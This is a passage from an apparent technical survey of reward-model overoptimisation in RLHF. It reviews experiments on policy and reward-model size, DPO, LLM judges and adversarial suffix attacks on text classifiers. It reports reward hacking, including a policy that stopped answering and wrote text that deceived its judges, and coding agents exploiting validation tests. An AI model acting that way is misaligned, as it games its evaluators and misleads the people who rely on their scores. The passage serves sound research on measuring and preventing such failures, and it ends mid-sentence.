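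Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, not from theory. The best-of-N curve is better supported because it correctly predicted a later experiment with far more samples. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law needed an extra constant and came out close to the logarithm.

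### How much a larger reward model helps

For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the effect of size appeared only in β, which fell as reward models grew.

Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as growing robustness. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and the αd part of the gold reward rises less steeply. They attribute the difference between these slopes to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Under this interpretation, a smaller β means the proxy stays accurate further from its training data.

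This is a plausible reading of a fitted constant, but the experiment does not show what caused it. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so some of the improvement may have come from larger proxies being more similar to the gold model that labelled their data. That part of the improvement would not carry over to human labels.

The improvement was also roughly logarithmic in size, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by about the same amount. Going from 300 million to 3 billion parameters adds 2.7 billion, but it reduces β only about as much as going from 3 million to 30 million, which adds 27 million. The table illustrates this trend with α = 1 and an invented fall in β of 0.05 per tenfold increase.

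| Relative size of reward model | β | KL at the peak (nats) | d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 41.0 | 6.4 | 2.24 |

As β falls, the KL at the peak rises proportionally faster, because it depends exponentially on α/β. But KL overstates the extra training this allows. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, is closer to a measure of training length. By that measure, a reward model a thousand times larger allows about 2.4 times as many steps before the peak. If parameters count as defence and steps as attack, the equivalent of the offence–defence slope would be about 0.12. A developer who scaled parameters and steps in proportion would soon train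 well past the peak.

That figure depends on the invented trend and on the choice of units. The reward model looks much better when best-of-N is counted in samples, as the jump from 1,400 to 6,100 samples suggests. The trend also could not continue indefinitely, because seven more tenfold increases in size would bring β in the table to zero, where the curve has no peak. The fits cover a thousandfold range of sizes ending at 3 billion parameters and give little guidance far beyond it.

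Gold scores also improved and overoptimisation shrank when Gao and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons, though α and β followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies improved faster above that threshold but did not need substantially fewer comparisons to reach it, which Gao and colleagues say contradicts some of their other internal findings. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. If so, a developer could estimate robustness from that loss without running an optimisation experiment.

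A KL penalty did not improve robustness. In runs where the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably increase the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was the same as that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

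### A larger policy against the same reward model

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Runs against a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

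The larger policy was expected to peak earlier because it would find the reward model's errors more efficiently. It did not, and its KL after a given number of training steps was lower than the smaller policy's.

Their tentative explanation treats training as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward model's scores as the evidence. A larger policy is a better prior because it models the human demonstrations more accurately, but the evidence is the same for larger and smaller policies. On this account, extra parameters give the policy a better starting point but no additional ability to exploit the reward model.

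If this holds generally, a developer can move to a larger policy without needing a larger reward model to keep the peak in the same place, and would need one only to optimise for longer or harder. But the evidence is limited. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, while their reward models spanned a thousandfold range, and they say that testing more policy sizes might reveal a trend. They also thought neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model. Other researchers have still relied on the result. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to justify its choice of policy.

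### Capable agents and hand-written rewards

Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents often did worse on the true objective. They built four simulated environments and wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for them by hand. They then trained agents on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

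| Environment | The agent's task | Proxies | True reward fell | Abrupt change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive some of the cars on a busy road | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | Tighten or loosen social distancing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Fly a plane and shoot enemies | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | Give insulin to a simulated diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged their cars and slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars already on the motorway drive faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped cars raised the average journey time. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for such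 a change, where proxy reward jumps and true reward drops at a threshold size. Experiments with agents below the threshold would have given little warning of this behaviour.

Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In a traffic task, letting the agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly raised the true reward and then lowered it, although they do not list that proxy among the five failures. Whether a proxy appears to fail can therefore depend on whether model size or training time is varied.

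Optimisation could also fail when the proxy was not obviously bad. Across 30 simulated runs of a given agent, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where optimisation later did damage. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation.

Some of the failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective, though the traffic failures are harder to dispute. The glucose proxy rewards low medical risk, and larger agents did reduce that risk. This counts as a failure because the true reward is the patient's expected cost, and the extra insulin these agents used cost more than they saved on emergency visits. In the COVID simulation, larger agents kept both infections and average restrictions low by acting early. This counts against them only because the true reward includes the political cost of restrictions without visible illness.

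The results of Pan and colleagues and those of Gao and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in three ways. First, Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL. Second, Pan and colleagues' agents learned from scratch, so a small one might simply lack the skill to carry out an exploit. Both of Gao and colleagues' GPT-3 policies could already write fluent answers of any kind that the reward model might overrate. Third, a hand-written reward has one particular flaw, which an agent either exploits or misses. A learned reward model has many small errors, and averaging over thousands of prompts will tend to smooth out any sudden change when a policy discovers one.

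The traffic result is still a counterexample to any general claim that policy size does not matter. Because true reward may be hard to observe in practice, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. Every detector they report in detail scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

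### When the policy and the reward model are one network

In some newer methods the two sides cannot grow separately. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the e^(r/β) formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy, where β is the weight of the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

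r = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

plus a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry rule turns the policy itself into the reward model, and fitting one fits the other.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty weights. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward.

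All three methods overoptimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as KL increased. With weak penalties, the best result often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the others, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. So when policy and reward model grew together over this range, the reward model's added robustness outweighed any added ability of the policy to exploit it.

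The experiment cannot show why. A larger implicit reward model may have fewer errors, while a larger policy exploits no more of them, which would agree with Gao and colleagues. Alternatively, a larger policy may exploit more errors, but the better reward model more than makes up for it. These methods also learn from a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new answers and optimising them against a frozen reward model, so they put less adversarial pressure on the reward model than reinforcement learning does. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the compute to test larger models.

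They traced part of the size effect to answer length, which explained much more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features that are unreliable on unfamiliar text.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-N curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore carries over to a new setting, but these data are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

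Such training can go wrong even without any search. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with equal starting probabilities. One annotator prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. The training loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives each of them one half is optimal, but so is one that gives nearly all the probability to the third answer and splits the rest equally. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a policy can move probability to many more unseen answers without raising the loss.

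Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, how accurately an implicit reward model ranked pairs of answers had little relation to how good its summaries were. This counts somewhat against the idea that held-out loss predicts robustness, although Gao and colleagues tested that idea on reward models separate from the policy, whereas an implicit reward model is also the policy.

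### Later experiments with more policy sizes

In the closest later test, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against a fixed learned reward model. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks fell from 4.4 per cent for the smallest policy to 1.9 per cent for the largest. This confirms over a wider range that larger policies gain less. But the paper does not compare the KL at which each policy size's performance peaked, or the gap between proxy and true performance. Larger policies may gain less simply because they have fewer mistakes left to correct, so we cannot tell from the smaller gains whether they exploited the reward model more.

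Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model's size when training a 9-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 50.7 per cent on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. After PPO with four sampled answers per prompt, it averaged 52.3 per cent with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model did better, and they suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences. These benchmarks test quality more directly than a gold model does, and they show a modest benefit from a larger reward model, though not on every kind of task.

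*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models that answer questions about images, larger policies exploited the reward less. The study trained policies of four sizes to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones, using automatic rules as the reward instead of a learned reward model. One rule scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusal, and another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A model with 235 billion parameters then judged which outputs exploited the reward, and whether each was worse than the same policy's output before reinforcement learning.

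| Policy size | Outputs exploiting the form-only rule | Outputs exploiting the keyword rule | Outputs worse than before, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger policies exploited the bad reward less often under the form-only rule, with most of the improvement coming by 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, 54.9 per cent of outputs were worse than before training.

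Yao and colleagues then tried an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Here the effect of size depended on the training algorithm. Under DAPO, the share of exploiting outputs fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent at 8 billion. Under RLOO, it stayed at 67 to 68 per cent, while the average loss of quality grew with size. These results all come from one family of models and depend on a judge from the same family.

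These results may differ from Pan and colleagues' because the exploits take different amounts of skill. Any of these policies can refuse a question, so a larger one has no advantage in finding that exploit, and it is better at earning reward as intended. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, holding up a slip road at the right moment to speed up motorway traffic takes a more capable policy. If so, larger policies should be safer against rewards whose flaws are easy to exploit and more dangerous against rewards whose flaws are hard to exploit. None of these experiments tested this by varying the difficulty of the exploit.

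Results from coding agents give some support to the first half of that guess. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how far agents exploited the validation tests on long programming tasks and found that more capable models did so less, although all models scored nearly the same on those tests. However, the agents were not training against a learned reward model.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) varied whether policies wrote out their reasoning before answering, rather than their size. It trained both kinds on a fake reward and counted how many answers contained the word "absolutely" during training. The flaw was easy to find, and both kinds ended close to the maximum, but the reasoning policies exploited it sooner. A comparison made only at the end of training would have missed this difference.

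## Optimising against language-model judges of different sizes

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and their reward models output just a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges, which write their verdicts as text. They trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B), and policies of four sizes, from 0.6B to 8B.

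Training against larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Larger policies also reached higher scores, but when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy began to get worse much sooner than the others. Both findings depend on a single gold judge's ratings, and there are good reasons to doubt some of them.

### Votes, gold judge, proxy judges and policies

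The task was to write short stories. The original labels came from LitBench, a dataset that pairs stories written for the same prompt and marks the one with more Reddit votes as better, though no reader had to choose between the two.

Raychev and colleagues trained a 32B model, the gold judge, on 21,000 of these pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, trained the smaller proxy judges on those labels, and trained the policies on the proxy judges' preferences. All the judges and policies were models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

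Some proxy judges were answer-only, outputting just "A" or "B", and learned by copying the gold judge's verdicts. Others wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their reward depended only on whether the final verdict matched the gold judge's. Because the two types differ in training method as well as output format, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

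The policies learned through online DPO. Instead of reusing a fixed set of comparisons, the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the proxy judge picks one, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)).

Here y⁺ is the story the judge picked, y⁻ is the other one, π₀ is a frozen reference policy, β is the penalty weight, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). The judge saw each pair in both orders, and training skipped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. Because the stories come from the policy as it changes, it can search for the judge's errors in a way that ordinary DPO does not allow.

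To track quality, Raychev and colleagues saved stories every ten training steps, had the gold judge compare them, and turned the results into Elo ratings. Elo, which comes from chess, is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91 per cent. Only differences within one set of ratings are meaningful, so a policy's Elo under the gold judge is not directly comparable with its Elo under a proxy judge. Most runs lasted about 460 steps, and the table gives the average of each run's five best gold ratings.

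| Policy | Judge | Answer-only: top-five gold Elo | Answer-only: step of peak | Reasoning: top-five gold Elo | Reasoning: step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 420 | about 1326 | about 320 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 460 | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 430 | 1437 | 440 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 450 | 1402 | about 130 |

### Larger judges

With a 4B policy, moving from a 4B to a 14B answer-only judge added 163 points. At that gap, the gold judge would choose the stories of the policy trained with the larger judge about 72 per cent of the time. Moving from 4B to 8B added 46 points and moving from 8B to 14B added 117, so enlarging a judge can be worthwhile even when it is already larger than the policy.

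Reasoning judges improved less regularly with size. Going from a 4B to an 8B judge added about 160 points, but going from 8B to 14B lost 51. Each setting had only one training run, so the drop might not replicate.

### Larger policies

Under the 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their highest gold ratings near the end of training. The 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. At 192 prompts per step, these peaks came after roughly 61,000 pairs of stories for the 4B policy and 25,000 for the 8B policy.

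The 4B policy's decline was a clear case of overoptimisation. In a separate set of ratings, its gold Elo fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its Elo under its training judge rose from 1808 to 1972.

This is the pattern Gao and colleagues expected in 2022 but did not find; in their experiments, policy size barely moved the peak. It fits the idea that larger policies find a judge's errors with less search, but the evidence is weak. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas these peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy may change more per step. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL records of uncertain origin and did not rely on them. The ratings were also noisy. In one run, gold Elo rose by 128 points between two snapshots ten steps apart. Noise of that size could considerably shift the step at which a peak appears, though it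 is a less convincing explanation for a difference of 190 steps.

Policies trained against answer-only judges showed no such early decline, and the 4B and 8B policies both peaked after step 400. But the runs may have been too short for a decline to appear. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, weakening the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold Elo from 357 to 1122. If loosening the penalty still helped that much, those policies had probably not yet been optimised far enough for their gold Elo to fall.

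The runs with reasoning judges come closest to directly testing whether a judge can keep pace with a stronger policy. Doubling the policy from 4B to 8B moved the peak from about step 320 to about step 130. Doubling the judge from 4B to 8B while keeping the policy at 4B delayed the peak to step 460, where the run ended. Raychev and colleagues did not train an 8B policy against an 8B reasoning judge. If that run peaked at step 320 or later, the judge would have kept pace over this range.

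### What a doubling is worth

Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula in which gold Elo rises by a fixed amount each time the size of the policy or the judge doubles. For top-five ratings, the formula gives the following values.

| Judge type | Elo per doubling of policy | Elo per doubling of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

Both numbers in the first row are gains in story quality. Doubling the policy adds 176 points because larger models write better stories, so there is no loss for a larger judge to make up. The ratio 176/136, or 1.3, therefore doesn't show how many times a developer must double the judge for each doubling of the policy. Whether a judge keeps pace with a stronger policy depends on how much optimisation it can withstand before quality falls. The ratings don't measure this, because they average the five best snapshots and leave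 out any decline after the peak. For example, the 8B policy under the 4B reasoning judge has a higher top-five rating than the 4B policy, even though it started to decline much sooner.

Every run had either a 4B policy or a 4B judge, so the data cannot show whether a larger judge matters more for a larger policy. An exchange rate would need to reflect this, but the formula assumes that the effects of policy size and judge size add up. It accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in top-five ratings, though it has six adjustable constants and was fitted to only 16 runs.

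With 12B parameters in total, the better split between policy and judge depended on the type of judge. With an answer-only judge, an 8B policy with a 4B judge beat a 4B policy with an 8B judge by 132 points. With a reasoning judge, the 4B policy with the 8B judge won by 86 points. Systems with the same number of parameters can also need very different amounts of compute, because a reasoning judge must generate a long text for every verdict.

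### Accurate judges that train worse policies

On held-out pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. Yet policies trained with reasoning judges peaked lower in every setting except the 0.6B policy with a 4B judge. The average difference across all eight settings was 126 Elo points. Raychev and colleagues resampled the comparisons to estimate the uncertainty, and found that five of the eight differences were clearly above zero. These estimates leave out the variation between training runs, which could be large. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peaks, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

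A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy, even when the judges compared were versions of the same model. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, although it was less accurate (79.2 per cent against 82.3 per cent).

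Two judges with the same error rate can train very different policies, and the DPO loss helps explain why. A wrong verdict swaps the two stories, which changes the loss from −log σ(βΔ) to −log σ(−βΔ). This adds exactly βΔ to the loss, so the mistake pushes Δ down and makes the better story less likely relative to the worse one. How that push affects the rest of the policy's writing depends on the pair. Errors that all favour the same bad habit will reinforce it, while scattered errors may largely cancel.

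During the policy's training, the judges also see different text from the pairs of human stories used to measure their accuracy. They compare pairs of the policy's own stories, which change as it learns. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge may learn arguments that lead to the right verdict on human stories but fail on the policy's. They did not test this, and they could not reliably measure how often the judges agreed on the policies' stories.

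### Doubts about the gold judge

The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share the preferences of the answer-only proxies. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, on unfamiliar stories, all the fine-tuned judges may revert towards the preferences of the models they started from. If so, some of the answer-only advantage would reflect similarity to the gold judge rather than better writing.

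Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, on the peak stories from two settings with a 4B policy. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons and the reasoning policy's in 38. The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14B judges. They call this inconclusive, but both results are well below what the gold ratings imply. The gaps between peaks in those ratings, 135 and 269 points, correspond to about 27 and 33 wins out of 40. The size of the answer-only advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge. The test was also lenient, because the second judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model.

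The stories give another reason for doubt. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak shared the same opening line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise a policy for starting nearly every story the same way, though a reader who asked for several stories would notice. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, variety is an attribute that the gold judge leaves out, and training reduced it.

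Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite ranking with a gold judge that reasons. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and their proxies were Qwen3 judges that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained policies with 4B to 8B parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, which is much heavier optimisation than Raychev and colleagues used. All the answer-only judges, from 1.7B to 14B, were eventually overoptimised, giving near-perfect scores to policies that the gold judge rated badly. With larger judges, this generally happened later and the gold judge's scores peaked higher, which supports the finding that judge size helps.

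With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising to the end of training. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the strongest policy and found that it had stopped answering requests and was writing text that deceived the judges into giving it high scores. The same outputs won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against a Gemini model on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The policy had learned to exploit both the proxy and the gold judge, so a rising gold score is weak evidence of robustness when the gold judge is another language model.

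The reasoning judges' success depended heavily on how they were trained. The successful ones first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained by reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage, policies overoptimised as they had with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In both, the best results came from judges that imitated the gold judge's full output, which was only a verdict in Raychev and colleagues' study but included reasoning in Liu and colleagues'. Such judges probably share more of the gold judge's errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error loses no gold score. This would explain both rankings even if neither format is more robust, but neither study tested it.

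Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning judges trained to write longer reasoning produced policies with higher gold scores. This differs from giving a finished model more time to reason while someone attacks it. The extra reasoning took a lot of compute, and the judges needed as many GPUs as the policy's training.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers was again a poor predictor of whether policies would overoptimise against it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B answer-only judge given a marking guide for each prompt scored 89.7, but policies still overoptimised against it. A 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the gold score of policies trained against it kept rising.

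### When accuracy on fixed pairs predicts training results

Earlier studies had found that accuracy predicts training results only loosely. In the simplest theory, where error is normal and independent of the gold reward, accuracy alone would be enough to predict them. If a is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, each extra point of proxy reward brings sin²(π(a − ½)) points of gold reward, where π is the constant. The gain is 0.50 points at 75 per cent accuracy and 0.90 points at 90 per cent.

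Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the theory with ten 8B reward models, each trained on data with a different share of labels flipped at random. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved when it optimised one of the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain achieved was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the models perfectly. Some reward models with similar accuracy led to different amounts of overoptimisation, which contradicts the theory. Random flips add no systematic bias for a policy to exploit, so accuracy may predict less well for ordinary reward models.

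The choice of test pairs matters a great deal. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 reward models for mathematics, where correct answers provide a true reward. It measured overoptimisation as the area between the proxy and true reward curves under best-of-N, divided by the area under the true curve, and examined how well 16 kinds of test predicted it.

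Tests that paired a human-written solution with one from an early version of GPT-4 explained at most 3 per cent of the variation. The human solutions were about half as long as typical machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. A test with three correct and three incorrect solutions from a range of models explained 94 per cent for one policy and 84 per cent for another. These figures probably overstate how well the best test predicts, since Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs on only 14 reward models. The designs that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting results after PPO.

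Public benchmarks also use prompts and answers that differ from those in a given training run. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, while a policy is being trained, the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts, so accuracy on anything else can be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark correlated negatively with the results. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, recommends it for choosing a reward model for best-of-N, but describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Similarly, Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that, in its developers' experience, a higher benchmark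 score did not reliably lead to a better model after training.

Wen and colleagues tried using test answers from the policy itself, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. They collected those answers before optimising the policy, so the answers could not include the unusual outputs that a policy finds during optimisation.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. They had nine reward models each rank 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each reward model's rankings to train a separate copy of an 8B Llama model with ordinary DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. A reward model's accuracy on a separate set of human preferences best predicted how well its policy did in the votes, with a correlation of up to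 0.80. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with how well the policies did.

| Reward model | Parameters | Arena rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | 1178 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 |

Arena ratings use the Elo scale, and each is uncertain by about 10 points. Larger reward models helped far less here than they did for Raychev and colleagues. The 70B Athene model was barely distinguishable from the 8B one, the 20B InternLM2 model did clearly worse than the 7B one, and the policy trained with the 340B model had the lowest rating. Ordinary DPO on 8,000 pairs is a light form of optimisation, so larger reward models might still hold up better under a longer search. But this is the only experiment in which people rated the policies,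 and their ratings showed no consistent benefit from a larger reward model.

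## Attack and defence compute in text classifiers

The experiments on reward models and judges measured the policy's search in nats, samples or training steps, and the scorer's strength in parameters. Without a common unit, they could not show how much one side must increase its effort when the other side does. Howe and colleagues measured both sides' effort in compute. They attacked text classifiers, trained the classifiers on the attacked inputs, and attacked them again. At every model size they compared, the attacker could keep up with the defender while increasing compute more slowly. Larger models improved the defender's position, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but this forecast rests on a few noisy measurements.

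### Tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues built the classifiers from two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and all were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a class, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task.

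| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest and largest Pythia | Accuracy before attack, smallest and largest Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 96.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 60.9%, 60.9% | 67.0%, 71.0% |
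| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5%, 99.5% | – |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6%, 96.0% | – |

The Helpful and Harmless tasks are the closest to reward modelling. Their labels are human preferences, and the classifier reads both conversations and picks one, as a judge does. They are also by far the hardest tasks, with no model reaching 75 per cent accuracy when guessing gives 50 per cent.

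A seventh task, StrongREJECT, required Qwen2.5 chat models to refuse harmful requests. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the model had answered a request it had previously refused.

The attacks used random, beam and gradient-guided searches, each run on one input at a time, to find a short piece of text that changes the classification when added to the end of the input. In Helpful and Harmless, the added text came after both conversations and was part of neither, whereas a policy can change only its own answer.

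Howe and colleagues chose a different search length for each task to keep the attack's success rate from being close to 0 or 100 per cent. The gradient-guided search ran for ten steps on Spam and IMDB but only two on the preference tasks, Helpful and Harmless. This suggests that the preference classifiers were probably much easier to fool, perhaps because a model that is right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time gives both answers similar probabilities on many inputs.

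### Size without adversarial training

Larger classifiers were sometimes more robust. On IMDB, the gradient-guided search fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly 100 per cent of inputs and the largest on fewer than 20 per cent. On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and size made no difference on WordLength. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size improved robustness somewhat on IMDB and Harmless, did not improve it on Spam, and had no clear effect on Helpful.

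Robustness improved steadily with model size only on StrongREJECT. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. If they are right, size matters mainly because larger models learn more from robustness training.

The results on the two preference tasks are therefore mixed for reward models. Larger size helped on Harmless in both model families, but on Helpful the largest Pythia model was no more accurate than the smallest, even before an attack.

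### How success grows with attack compute

The effect of attack compute was much more regular. If p is the attack success rate and K the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly followed a straight line of the form

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀ K + b.

The left-hand side is the log odds of success, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 10^a. When success is rare, p nearly equals the odds, so it grows as a power of compute. The failure rate 1 − p shrinks as a power of compute when success is common.

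Suppose that a is 1, an invented value, and that an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Ten times as much compute raises the success rate to 9 per cent, a hundred times to 50 per cent, and a thousand times to 91 per cent. A classifier that looks safe against an attack with little compute may therefore fail against the same kind of attack with more.

Larger Pythia models took more search steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models took about the same number regardless of size. In both families, attacking a larger model always used more compute, because each step runs the model. To allow for this, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. By that measure, attack success usually rose more slowly with compute for larger models. There were exceptions, such as beam search on Spam, where it rose faster for larger models in both families.

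### Training on attacked inputs

Howe and colleagues then defended the classifiers with adversarial training, which repeats the same steps in every round:

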